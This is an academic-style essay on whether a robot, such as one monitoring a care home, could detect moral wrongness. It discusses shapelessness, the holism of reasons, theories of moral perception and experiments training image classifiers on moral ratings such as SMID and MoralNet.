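Multiple realisation means that physically different things can have the same higher-level property. McNaughton and Rawling give the example of tin openers, which are all physical objects but don't form a category in physics. A hand-cranked wheel and a hooked blade have little in common apart from what they do. We can still describe what they do without evaluating it, and a robot could test for it by trying them on a tin. Similarly, if cruel acts were physically varied but all involved, say, pleasure in another's suffering, cruelty would be multiply realised but still have a non-moral shape. Defenders of shapelessness deny that any non-moral description, at any level, picks out the cruel acts.

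Väyrynen also distinguishes the claim that the meaning of a moral word contains no non-moral pattern from the claim that the things it applies to share none. Even if nobody could find a pattern by thinking about the word "good," all good things might turn out to be pleasant, and moral inquiry might discover this much as chemists discovered the composition of water. A robot could use that discovery whether or not it was part of what "good" means. Only the claim about things counts against a robot tracking goodness this way, and McDowell's example of the outsider supports it less than it supports the claim about meanings.

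Väyrynen's main objection is that shapelessness is not special to morality. He thinks that we can't specify what "painful" applies to without some understanding of pain, and that even "horse" and "red" resist definition in independent terms. He concludes that shapelessness does not have the consequences for theories of ethics that philosophers have drawn from it. It may not rule out reliable detection by machines either, since image classifiers recognise horses without being given a definition. But most horses look alike in ways that a camera can pick up, while a kick and a forgotten invitation do not.

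### The argument from learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that moral terms must have a shape. They begin with how people revise their moral verdicts after learning new descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that the act was wrong. We then learn that it was necessary to save a life, and judge that it was right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original verdict.

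Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's case in detail. The case starts from the premise that people can use moral terms competently, which means applying them correctly to new cases. But people learn from a finite number of examples, so nobody learns the word "wrong" by going through every possible wrong act. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation of how people still apply such terms correctly is that the examples have something in common and that learners pick up on it.

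The pattern that unites the examples need not be simple. Wittgenstein thought that games share no single feature and are related only by overlapping resemblances, as members of a family are. Chess and tennis both have winners, for instance, and tennis and catch both use a ball. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that such items still have a disjunctive commonality, meaning that each has at least one feature from a certain list. The list might be enormously complex, and competent speakers might be unable to state it, but their success in classifying new cases is the evidence that it exists.

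They also argue from what they regard as a platitude, that predicates apply because of how things are. If someone objects to contraception because it is unnatural, we ask why they don't also object to spectacles. The question makes sense only if moral differences must depend on differences in the acts themselves. If wrong acts had nothing in common at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that people managed to apply one word consistently to those acts and to nothing else.

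The argument gives some hope that robots could track moral properties. If children can learn "wrong" from a limited number of examples, the examples must contain a pattern, and a machine could in principle find it too.

### Tsu's defence of shapelessness

Tsu replies that competence might have other explanations. He first raises Jay Garfield's worry about how anyone could learn the supposed pattern. If the pattern is short and clear, it is odd that nobody has stated it convincingly. If it is enormously complex, someone needs to explain how people with limited minds learn it, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not do.

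Eleanor Rosch's experiments in psychology suggest a rival account, in which people learn many concepts through prototypes, sets of features that typical members have and others may lack. Her subjects identified a robin as a bird faster than they identified a penguin. Tsu argues that if everyone relied on a feature shared by all birds, it would be unclear why penguins take longer. John Horty's work on default reasoning supports a similar view. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, and they withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. They are competent with a generalisation that has exceptions, not one that is true of every bird.

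Tsu also develops McDowell's idea that the cases belong together because of how people respond to them. Competent speakers share interests, feelings and a sense of what matters, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, and Chinese observers see filial piety. An outsider might watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why the term "filial piety" applied. Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that the acts must have a common shape, which is much harder to establish than McDowell's position, because he does not need to prove that they have none.

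Tsu answers the argument from the platitude by pointing out that people apply the word "jade" consistently to jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that differ in structure and chemical composition. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that every piece of jade has the property of being jadeite or nephrite. Tsu thinks this kind of commonality is trivial, since no moral theorist would gain anything by proving that all acts of stealing and killing are acts of stealing or killing. It is also not clear that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude, since judging two acts too different to deserve the same word requires a standard of similarity, and his opponents have not supplied one.

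Tsu describes his defence as limited, claiming that shapelessness remains tenable despite these objections. That seems right, because Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not shown that competence requires a feature common to every case.

His replies are less of a problem for someone building a robot. Prototypes and defaults are regularities, and a system that learned them would be right in typical cases even if it went wrong in unusual ones. The jade example also doesn't demonstrate shapelessness, because a laboratory can identify both minerals by chemical tests. A machine could therefore apply the word "jade" correctly by using a two-item list. Tsu considers such a list trivial, and it wouldn't interest a theorist who wants to know what unifies jade, but it would be adequate for sorting stones.

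Competent people are also physical beings, so if they can sort new cases correctly, some physical process leads from what reaches their senses, together with their memories and upbringing, to the right answer. McDowell's argument therefore cannot show that no physical system could do the sorting. It does suggest that the process depends on human concerns as much as on the scene. A robot that measured every act precisely but had no model of what people find hurtful or humiliating would have no basis for continuing the list of cruel acts as people do.

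### Reasons that change direction

Shapelessness is a thesis about everything a moral term applies to, while a related thesis, the holism of reasons, is about what one feature contributes to one act. According to holism, a feature that counts against an act in one context may count for it, or not count at all, in another. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that shapelessness requires a radical form of holism. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of holism, explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*.

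In one of his non-moral examples, an object looks red to me, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe that the object is red, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason.

Dancy thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, and that is usually a reason to do it. But if that person is sweating because they are torturing somebody, the fact that wiping their brow would be considerate is no reason to do it. This is a particular problem for a robot that detects thick properties, because it could identify consideration perfectly and still go wrong if it treated consideration as always making an act better.

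Holism is compatible with a pattern, as the calculation at the start of this section shows. Holding counts against the carer's conduct when the resident is steady and in favour of it when she is about to fall, yet one short rule covers every case. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever describe this kind of reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Generalists, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, can accept that features change direction as long as the changes follow rules. On one reading, even Kant accepted this, because he thought promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when doing so is consistent with the moral law.

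Dancy responds that if holism is true, any principles that happen to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness were identical to non-malicious pleasure, a principle linking them would not be accidental, even though pleasure would count for nothing when it was malicious. The dispute matters for tracking because a robot could rely on an accidental pattern for as long as it lasted, but past success would give the robot's owners little reason to expect the pattern to hold in a new kind of case.

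Dancy also objects to repairing principles by adding conditions. Suppose that a promise is a reason to act only if nobody extracted it under duress. The absence of duress is then what he calls an enabling condition. It allows the promise to count in favour of keeping it, but does not itself count in favour. Putting every such condition into the rule would guarantee that a reason is present somewhere, but Dancy sees no need for that guarantee. The distinction between reasons and enabling conditions matters for understanding why an act is right, but it matters less to a robot that only has to reach the right verdict, because the robot has to check both. The difficulty for the robot is that nobody knows whether the list of conditions is finite.

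McKeever and Ridge argue that people with limited minds could not reliably gain moral knowledge in new situations unless a finite number of features could serve as reasons, with a finite number of conditions that enable or defeat them. Dancy's account of experience does not require a finite list. On his account, a person who has seen tact matter in one case knows to look for it in the next, but must still check whether and how it matters there. On this view, a robot that automatically applied a lesson from a past case to a new one would be reasoning badly, even when it happened to be right.

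### Whether moral perception needs rules

Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, approaches the same dispute by asking how people notice what matters morally. Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, proposed that they use "rules of moral salience", which pick out features that deserve moral attention, such as lying, stealing or helping. Tsu objects that almost anything can deserve it. The colour of a man's shoelaces is normally irrelevant, but it matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones on their date. No finite list of rules would mention yellow shoelaces. Herman could answer that the rule about promises covers them. Tsu replies that a man might be fully committed to that rule and still fail to notice his shoelaces at the end of a tiring day, so having the rule is not enough to see what matters.

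He then tests McKeever and Ridge's view that exceptions can become part of the rules. Having promised to do something counts in favour of doing it, unless someone coerced the promise. But if I coerce you into promising not to harm innocent people, you should keep your word, so the exception needs an exception. The rule would also need clauses for a promise to kill a friend's enemy, a promise to strangle a neighbour's cat, and a promise that the other person has asked you not to keep. A shorter rule would say that promises count unless their content is immoral, but this would not help a robot, which would need to detect immorality to apply it.

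Tsu proposes that people are sensitive to whatever matters in the case in front of them. The features that could matter may be infinite in number, but only a few are present on any one occasion, and a morally perceptive person notices those, as an experienced critic notices what matters in a painting. People also do not seem to consult rules. Someone who gets a joke does not work out that it is funny from a theory of humour, and someone who promises to meet his wife for dinner does not first check whether she has coerced him.

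However, how perception feels is weak evidence of how it works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules. Tsu recognises that moral rules might also operate without our awareness. He responds with the frame problem, which is the difficulty of picking out what is relevant in a situation without going through everything that is not. In an example he borrows from Daniel Dennett, a robot has to remove a time bomb from a wagon, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still checking which features of its circumstances are relevant. People would face the same problem if they checked every exception to every rule, even unconsciously, and they evidently do not face it.

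This is a good argument against a robot that works through a list of rules and exceptions. It does not extend easily to systems that learn from examples, because they do not have to consider exceptions one at a time. Tsu himself draws support from Paul Churchland's account of the brain as a network that stores prototypes and needs no strict moral rules. If moral perception works this way in people, it might work similarly in an artificial network, though the network would still have to learn the right prototypes. Tsu's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that moral perception must use explicit rules than to doubt that machines could ever have something like it.

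### A pattern among intentions, consent and roles

To show that rules of salience have exceptions, Tsu lists acts that lack their usual moral importance. A nurse causes pain with a needle, but the patient has rolled up his sleeve for a blood test. Someone lies while playing a game called "Bluffing", whose rules allow it. A two-year-old girl puts her hand on her grandmother's buttock, which would be serious if most other people did it.

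Tsu takes cases like these as evidence that what is morally salient has no natural shape. But they fit equally well with the view that there is a pattern among intentions, consent and social roles, even if there is none among forces, sounds and postures. In each case, we can say what makes the moral difference without using moral language. The patient has agreed to the needle, the players have accepted the rules of the game, and the toddler has no sexual intention.

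On this intermediate view, wrong acts could have a non-moral shape that sensor readings don't reveal, because "non-moral" covers much more than what a sensor can register. Wrongness would then resemble the tin openers, which take many physical forms but share one higher-level description. The view also fits Zangwill's claim, discussed earlier, that what makes an act right or wrong always includes someone's mental states. It can explain why a physical cue such as holding counts toward wrongness in one setting and against it in another, since the cue has no fixed connection with what the people involved want or intend.

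The higher-level description may itself contain moral language. Consent excuses the nurse only if it is valid, which requires that the patient was free to refuse and understood what would happen. How much pressure makes a choice unfree is partly a moral question. Roles raise a similar problem if having a role means having certain duties. Coerced promises also show that a feature such as agreement can have its own exceptions. The intermediate view makes a stable pattern more plausible than at the physical level, but McDowell could argue that concepts such as "valid consent" are also shapeless.

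If the view is right, better sensors alone would not be enough for a care-home robot. It would have to keep track of what the resident has agreed to, with whom, and whether she has since changed her mind. A nod, a squeeze of the hand and a signed care plan can all express the same consent, while a nod might mean yes to a walk or only to a cup of tea. The robot would also need to know who is a physiotherapist and who is a visitor, and it could not safely infer this from a tunic. Intentions would be even harder to identify. A carer who grips an arm to hurry someone along may move in exactly the same way as one who does so out of mistaken concern, so the robot might have to rely on what each carer said beforehand or did on other days.

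The test for tracking would therefore change. Its designers could show the robot the same few seconds of video twice, once after the resident had asked for help standing up and once after she had told the carer to leave her alone, and the robot should give different verdicts. They could then vary only how she expressed her request, whether by speaking, by gesturing or through a note she dictated that morning, and the robot's verdict should stay the same.

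## How people perceive moral features, and what a robot would lack

People also start from physical inputs. When a visitor to the care home watches a carer grip a resident's arm, the visitor receives light and sound, and neither contains a signal for wrongness. Yet the visitor may think at once, "He shouldn't be doing that." Philosophers disagree about what happens in between. The visitor may perceive the wrongness, infer it from existing beliefs, notice the facts that make the act wrong, or have an emotion that presents the act as wrong. A robot would have something different to copy under each account.

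### Perceiving wrongness through its grounds

Audi builds his theory on the fact that people perceive some things by perceiving others. We see a tree by seeing the colour and shape of its foliage, but we do not see the colour by seeing anything else. In his view, a wrong act is always wrong because of some other feature, such as being a lie, a broken promise or a stabbing. Someone who roughly understands why such features matter can perceive the act's wrongness by perceiving those features.

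A dog perceives some of those features too, so Audi adds a felt response to his account. Suppose aid workers give each family one box of food, and a small family gets a larger box than the others. An onlooker may sense that the larger box does not fit the family's need. This sense of "unfittingness" is part of how the onlooker experiences the scene, rather than a separate, later thought. It can be emotional, as it probably is for someone who sees a man deliberately spill hot tea on his wife's hand, but the theory does not require emotion.

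One objection is that nobody could draw an injustice the way they can draw a cup's shape from how it looks. Audi accepts this but denies that all perception has to work like a map. Guests at a dinner can see that their host is furious by seeing his red face and hearing him shout. They perceive his anger through its effects. People perceive a wrong through its grounds instead, but Audi sees no reason why only effects should make something perceptible. He answers the causal objection similarly. When someone recognises a friend at an airport, colours and shapes cause the recognition. In the same way, the features that make an act wrong can cause a perception of its wrongness, even if the wrongness itself causes nothing.

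A robot could reproduce much of this structure. Audi holds that a perceptual moral belief does not rest on premises, even if the brain does a lot of processing to form it, and a trained classifier also goes from readings to a verdict without using premises. He also does not require the perceiver to have moral concepts. A toddler who sees a babysitter slap her brother and make him cry may be upset in a way she would not be if he cried just as hard over a stubbed toe. Audi suggests that children may make such distinctions before they have a concept of wrongness. To make the same distinction, a robot would have to respond to what caused the tears, since the crying could be identical in both cases.

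The robot would lack the felt response. For Audi, all perception involves some appearance in consciousness. By that standard, a robot without consciousness perceives neither wrongness nor the colour of the carer's tunic, so it lacks perception in general, not just moral perception. In people, the felt response also normally disposes them to believe that the act is wrong because of the features they have perceived. An ordinary output signal could play the same role in a robot, as long as it depended on the right features.

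### Trained judgement that feels like sight

Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, offers an explanation that brings human judgement closer to what a machine does. He disputes the claim that moral properties can be part of the content of perceptual experience, as colours are, though he notes that Audi does not make this claim. He grants, for the sake of argument, that people can perceive complex properties, such as being a pine tree, and that beliefs can alter what people perceive. He still thinks the standard examples of seeing wrongness have a better explanation.

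The argument he attacks compares two people who see the hoodlums burning a cat. Norma feels revulsion, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex cannot feel empathy. He works out from the cat's behaviour and cries that it is in distress, applies moral norms he has learned, and also concludes that the act is bad. Norma's experience as a whole clearly differs from Alex's. Defenders of moral perception say the best explanation is that Norma perceives badness and Alex does not.

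Väyrynen replies that similar reasoning would imply that people can see protons. Marie, a trained physicist like the one in Harman's example, can "just see" from a vapour trail that a proton has passed. Her response is immediate, reliable and accompanied by a feeling of conviction, while an untrained person would have to work this out by reasoning. But her visual experience need not represent a proton, because years of practice could have turned a scientific judgement into a habit. He thinks Norma makes the same kind of habitual transition. What she sees combines with her background moral beliefs to produce a verdict, and emotions partly shaped by those beliefs make the verdict feel like a perception.

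This explanation also covers more cases. People respond to a photograph of a street child, an imagined hit-and-run and a written account of someone pushing a man off a footbridge much as they respond to events in front of them. Väyrynen argues that it is simpler to explain these responses by one general ability, which takes inputs from perception, imagination and belief, than by a perceptual ability for some cases and a different ability for the rest. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since evolution may have given people two mechanisms where one would have been enough.

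He finds further support in how people check their moral impressions. Someone who suspects that two lines only look unequal will measure them. When people suspect that an act only seems wrong, they usually check the impression as they would a line of thought, by looking for a fact they have missed or imagining the situation from another point of view.

If Väyrynen is right, Alex is a useful model for the robot's designers. Alex detects distress from outward signs, applies norms he has learned and gets the right answer without feeling revulsion. A robot could copy all of these steps, and a classifier that learned from examples could copy Norma's faster version.

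But copying the habit would not give the robot the beliefs behind it. People who come to think that eating meat is wrong may start to see other people's meals differently. If the managers of a care home come to think that holding residents down at mealtimes is wrong, their robot's classifier will keep treating it as acceptable until someone retrains it. A classifier that takes only camera images also cannot apply what it has learned to a resident's account of what happened last night. A person can do this easily, and in a care home such accounts may be the only evidence.

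### Noticing what matters

Norma had to notice the cat before she could judge the burning of it. Vance and Werner (2022) discuss this earlier step in *Attentional Moral Perception*, using an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John is vaguely aware of the woman, while Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable and so is in a position to offer up her own seat.

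Vance and Werner claim that people's attention tends to be sensitive to "moral difference-makers", the features that make a moral difference in a given situation. They also claim that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgements and decisions. Neither claim requires that anyone sees wrongness itself. Almost any perceptible feature can be a difference-maker. For example, the redness of a traffic light matters morally if a driver ran the light and hit a pedestrian, although redness rarely matters otherwise.

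They support the first claim with several kinds of experiment. Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel showed people words for 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is near the limit of awareness. Participants identified moral words, such as "justice" and "victim", more often and more quickly than non-moral words of similar length and frequency. The moral words were also more extreme and more arousing, but these differences did not fully explain the result. In a study of cheating, participants had to say which half of a screen contained more dots. In some trials, they earned money for choosing a particular side, whether or not it was correct. When they had a reason to cheat, they looked less at the places that would have shown them the correct answer.

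The best evidence for the second claim comes from an experiment by Yi Yang Teoh and colleagues, in which participants accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or at their partner's. With 10 seconds, where they looked first made no difference. In some trials, the experimenters chose at random which payoff participants had to look at first, and this also affected their generosity. Attention therefore seems to influence such choices, not merely reveal existing preferences.

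Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, objects that thought explains these results better than perception does. This is plausible for the word experiment, because "justice" and a non-moral word of the same length differ mainly in meaning, which only someone who can read them knows. She also proposes that a "salience structure" directs people's attention. This is the way a person's information is organised so that some of it comes to mind more readily. In a morally sensitive person, the structure centres on moral categories, but in some forms of prejudice it gives too much weight to social categories, such as race. The robot that relied on the staff tunic had a similar fault, because it gave weight to a person's role instead of the resident's balance.

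Attention is probably the easiest part of human moral competence to reproduce. Engineers can direct more of a robot's processing to hands and faces, or let it learn from examples which parts of a scene matter. Vance and Werner argue that people are sensitive to emotions by being sensitive to the facial expressions that go with them across a wide range of situations. This answers a possible objection that people attend to expressions, which only indicate the emotions that matter morally. A robot could use expressions as a proxy in the same way, if they correlated with emotions as reliably in the situations it met.

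Context is harder to reproduce. Across a large collection of ordinary scenes, red lights would have almost no correlation with wrongdoing, so a robot that looked for features that usually mattered would have little reason to look at the traffic light. People look at it after an accident because they know what it is for. The robot would need this kind of knowledge as well as statistics about where wrongs tend to occur.

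### Emotion and changes of mind

James Hutton, in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, agrees that attention helps people notice and accurately represent morally relevant facts. But he thinks attention alone cannot give them moral knowledge because, apart from a few trivial cases, no valid inference seems to lead from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. Joan can see how uncomfortable the woman is, but she cannot infer from that alone that she ought to give up her seat.

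Hutton's other argument concerns experiences that overturn moral beliefs. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress that sometimes justified capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris, heard the severed head fall into the box and became certain that no theory could justify it. Attention may explain why the experience was so vivid, but it doesn't explain why he changed his mind. He already knew what a guillotine did, and he could have attended to the facts and still applied his old theory to them. Hutton argues that Tolstoy's horror presented the execution as wrong, which gave him a reason to abandon the theory.

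On this account, morally skilled people tend to have emotions that fit the moral status of what they respond to. Emotions can draw on memory and background knowledge as well as perception, so they can reflect facts not visible in the scene, such as the history that makes a coded racist remark offensive. They also direct attention. Someone who begins to feel angry at a remark will watch the speaker more closely, and may notice a wry smile, realize the remark was a joke, and stop being angry.

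Hutton thinks this kind of correction allows even unreliable emotions to lead to knowledge. As an invented example, suppose someone gets angry 100 times and the anger is fitting 60 times. Of the 40 mistaken cases, 35 come with a warning sign, such as the smile, and the person heeds every one and forms no moral belief. If no fitting anger comes with such a sign, the person forms a moral belief in the other 65 cases, and 60 of those beliefs, or about 92%, are true, even though the anger was fitting only 60% of the time.

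Another possible explanation of Tolstoy's story is that he had always believed, without thinking much about it, that killing a helpless person is wrong, and that the execution made this belief impossible to ignore. Väyrynen's account could then explain the change as a conflict between two beliefs Tolstoy already had. Hutton thinks it is ad hoc to explain away every such case in this way. He also accepts that upbringing can give people emotions that do not fit, such as hostility towards those with harmless but unusual sexual preferences. His account therefore depends on good emotional training, just as a classifier depends on good labels.

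A robot could copy the correction process without having emotions. It could compute an alarm score from its camera, its recordings and the resident's care plan, keep watching while the score was high, and lower the score when it found an innocent explanation. It could also have something like a recalcitrant emotion, one that persists despite a contrary belief. Hutton's example is Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about turning in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, although he believes that doing so is his duty. If a robot's alarm score was high every time staff held residents down at mealtimes, although its rules allowed this, its designers would have a reason to review the rules.

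But if the robot had learned its score from human reactions, the score would only predict the raters' responses. Raters from a society comfortable with public executions might give them low scores, and a robot trained on those ratings would give the guillotine a low score too. Tolstoy was horrified by it even though his society accepted executions.

### Where the link to wrongness comes from

Someone who sees the burning of the cat as wrong, by any of these routes, has connected what is happening to the cat with wrongness. Faraci asks how people know the two are connected. He begins with a simpler case, in which a bus cuts in front of Norm and Vera's car, Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. Whether he perceives her anger or infers it, he knows she is angry only if he has some background knowledge of how her scowls relate to her moods.

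He then tests whether moral perception works in the same way. Replace the burning cat with a convincing mechanical one and the fire with a hologram. Nothing is suffering, but an onlooker who cannot tell the difference will still see the act as wrong. From results like this, Faraci argues:

1. People's perceptions of wrongness follow their experiences of certain non-moral features, even when no wrong is taking place.
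2. The best explanation is that the moral perceptions are based on the non-moral experiences.
3. When a perception of one thing is based on an experience of something else, it yields knowledge only if the person has background knowledge of a relation between the two.
4. Moral perception therefore yields knowledge only if people already know something about how non-moral features relate to moral ones.

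He calls these relations "moral bridge principles". An example might be that causing pain for fun is wrong. In his view, perception alone cannot give us knowledge of such principles, so it cannot be the source of all our moral knowledge, even if people do perceive wrongness.

Some philosophers could resist step 2 by saying that an experience of suffering can also be an experience of its wrongness, so that no principle is needed to connect the two. Faraci doubts this, because it seems possible to have any non-moral experience without having a particular moral one, but he admits that his reasons may not be decisive. Others could resist step 3 by saying that a reliable process gives people knowledge even if they have no idea why it works. Faraci replies that if someone could tell that others were angry without any behavioural cues, this ability would be so mysterious that it would be hard to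 accept that it provides knowledge.

The care-home robot would also be fooled by the mechanical cat. Its bridge principles, if it has any, are the connections it formed while learning to match the raters' verdicts, and the raters' competence would explain its reliability. Faraci describes a person in a similar position, Carla, who learned the word "wrong" as a child when adults pointed at things and called them wrong. She may now see suffering as wrong without any reasoning, but this does not explain her moral knowledge until we know how the adults, or whoever taught them, knew what to point at.

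A robot that learns from labels could at most pass on moral knowledge that people already had. Väyrynen says something similar about moral perceptions that depend on earlier beliefs. He compares them to memory, which on one view can preserve a person's justification for a belief but cannot create it, and he applies the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". Suppose the raters wrongly labeled one in ten holds as harmless. A robot that reproduced their labels perfectly would score 100% when tested against them, but it would be wrong about one hold in ten. If ten robots learned from the same labels and agreed, their agreement would be no better evidence than a single robot's verdict.

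People also get most of their moral principles from others, but they can come to reject them. Faraci discusses Sarah McGrath's example of Alice, who believes that homosexuality is wrong because she thinks scripture says so. As she gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, she gradually comes to believe that nothing is wrong with their relationship. Faraci points out that two convincing actors would also have changed her mind, so he does not think that she simply perceives that the relationship is permissible. Whatever the explanation, Alice gives up a principle that other people taught her. A classifier trained on her earlier verdicts could observe Bob and Chuck for years and still give the verdict she has abandoned.

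### Whether reliable tracking is enough

Suppose the raters were right, and the robot matches their judgement in new cases as well as familiar ones. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue that the robot would still not make its decisions for the right reasons. Their paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, is about weapons that choose their own targets. They first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, and that it requires abilities robots cannot have, such as perceiving certain facts as moral considerations. They then make the objection about reasons, granting for the sake of argument that a robot's decisions could be as good as a person's or better.

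They support this second argument with examples of human soldiers. In one, a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group joins a just war against them. Most people would be troubled by his taking part, even though he kills only legitimate targets. They also describe a sociopathic soldier, who takes no pleasure in harming people but does not see the harm as a reason against doing it. He is more like a robot than the racist is, because robots do not hate anyone. If giving him the power to kill is troubling, giving it to an equally indifferent machine may be too.

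However, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude only that the machine's decisions would be deficient in at least one respect, and other considerations could outweigh that deficiency. A resident's family would probably rather have a carer who steadies her out of concern than one who does it only because a supervisor is watching. But they might prefer an indifferent robot that catches her every time to a kind carer who misses one fall in five.

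Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, challenges the assumption that a machine must be phenomenally conscious, meaning that it has felt experience, to respond to moral reasons. If responding to a reason means recognising a consideration that counts for or against an act and adjusting one's behaviour to it, it is not obvious why this would require felt experience. A robot without such experience might then let go of a resident's arm because she objected, which is the right reason to let go.

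Even on this view, a robot would need to do more than give the right verdict. The robot that relied on the tunic judged its recordings correctly, but a tunic is not a reason to hold someone's arm. To respond to reasons, a robot would have to respond to the resident's objection itself and weigh it against the danger that she would fall. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that a thermostat also adjusts its behaviour to the temperature, and nobody thinks it treats the cold as a reason. Semler's argument removes the demand for feeling, but it is still hard to say how much more than a thermostat's sensitivity a robot would need.

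Robert Sparrow (2021) raises a different problem in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral*. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation. He also argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Suppose a carer has held a resident down to wash her. A colleague who has done the same work for 30 years, and who regrets some of what she did, tells him he should not have done it. He may take this seriously in a way he would not if the same words came from a loudspeaker. A robot has no life to give its words that force, so Sparrow thinks engineers could at best build a shallow imitation of ethics.

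A natural reply is that the carer did wrong whoever says so, and that a true verdict is useful even from a machine. This is a good reply where the robot's job is to detect something, because the staff can come and see for themselves whether the resident is struggling. It is less convincing where the job is to make the carer understand what he did, or to advise a daughter deciding whether her mother should be locked in at night. A care home could let the robot call the staff and leave those conversations to people.

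## Experiments with systems that classify moral content in images

Researchers have begun to build the part of the care-home robot that would learn moral verdicts from examples. Most of the experiments below use still pictures, and those that train a classifier follow the same steps. People rate each picture, for example by how immoral or praiseworthy the scene is, and the researchers combine the ratings into a label. They then train a neural network to reproduce the labels of some of the pictures and count how often its output matches the labels of the rest.

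Researchers test a network on pictures held back from training because a large network can memorise the label of every training picture without learning anything that applies to others. If it also does well on the held-back pictures, it must have learned some regularity that links the content of pictures to people's ratings. But the training and test pictures normally come from the same collection, so a good score is weaker evidence of how well the network would do on other kinds of picture, such as those from a robot's camera in a crowded common room.

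### The Socio-Moral Image Database

In *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) assembled 2,941 photographs for moral psychology, where most experiments had relied on written stories. They asked 476 online workers to find 20 pictures each on Flickr or Wikimedia Commons that represented two assigned ideas, such as theft, cruelty, teamwork or generosity. They added some pictures of their own, then removed any with restrictive licences, famous people, prominent text or commercial logos.

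Online workers in the United States and psychology students in Melbourne, 2,716 people in all, then gave the photographs more than 820,000 ratings. Each photograph received about 35 ratings on each of eight scales, all running from 1 to 5. One scale ran from "immoral/blameworthy" to "moral/praiseworthy", and two others measured how pleasant and how exciting the picture was. The remaining five came from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on a few innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. For each concern, raters marked how strongly the picture made them think about it. A photograph of an empty hospital bed could score high on care without showing anyone doing anything right or wrong.

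Individual raters often disagreed. Crone and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from the pictures and how much from other sources, such as different ideas of what a scale meant. For single ratings, the pictures accounted for between 40% and 60% of the variation on the morality scale and less than 40% on the five foundation scales.

Averaging removes much of this noise. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability:

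kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 30, this comes to 9/9.7, or about 0.93. The averages in the database reached at least 0.75 on all eight scales, so another group of similar raters would probably produce similar averages. Raters can still disagree with each other. If 15 people rate a picture 1 for morality and 15 rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as for a picture that everyone considers neutral. A network that output 3 for both pictures would match the labels perfectly, but its output for the first picture would not match any rater's opinion.

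Ratings of the same picture can also change. In *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation*, 30 people at Kyushu University judged photographs from the database after seeing cues, some of which suggested what kind of picture to expect. The paper reports a confirmation bias in their judgements. A network that receives only the photograph cannot reproduce such an effect.

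### MoralNet and the visual cortex

Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025), in *MoralNet*, trained a network to sort these photographs into ten categories. The categories are the virtue and vice of each moral foundation, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating, and the raters' majority vote determined each photograph's category. Lauer and colleagues started with AlexNet, an object-recognition network from 2012, trained it further on 2,352 of the photographs, and tested it on the other 589.

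MoralNet chose the right category for 27.4% of the test photographs, or about 161. Guessing at random among the ten categories would give about 10%. A program that received only AlexNet's estimates of which of 1,000 types of object each photograph contained reached 23.6%, or about 139. Programs that used only the colours, the number of people or the mix of coarse and fine detail did worse.

Moral training therefore led to about 22 more correctly classified photographs than a list of objects did. In a test of this size, each percentage has a standard error of almost two points, so a gap of 3.8 points suggests a real difference but does not establish one. Most of MoralNet's success could come from recognising objects, and Lauer and colleagues also think that object identity may be important. A knife in a picture may be a useful clue that people will think of harm, but its presence does not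 make an act wrong. Newer networks recognise objects much better than AlexNet, so a classifier could probably score higher than 27.4%.

Lauer and colleagues also compared the network with human brains. They showed 120 of the photographs to 30 people in an MRI scanner and recorded activity in the occipital lobe, which contains the visual cortex. A program learned to tell from this activity which of two moral categories a person was looking at. The researchers trained it on all but one participant, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. The program did better than chance for every pair of categories.

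They then used the brain activity to predict the values in MoralNet's final layer for the same photographs. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.19, about 80% of the highest possible given the noise in the data. By category, it ranged from 0.08 for authority to 0.25 for cheating.

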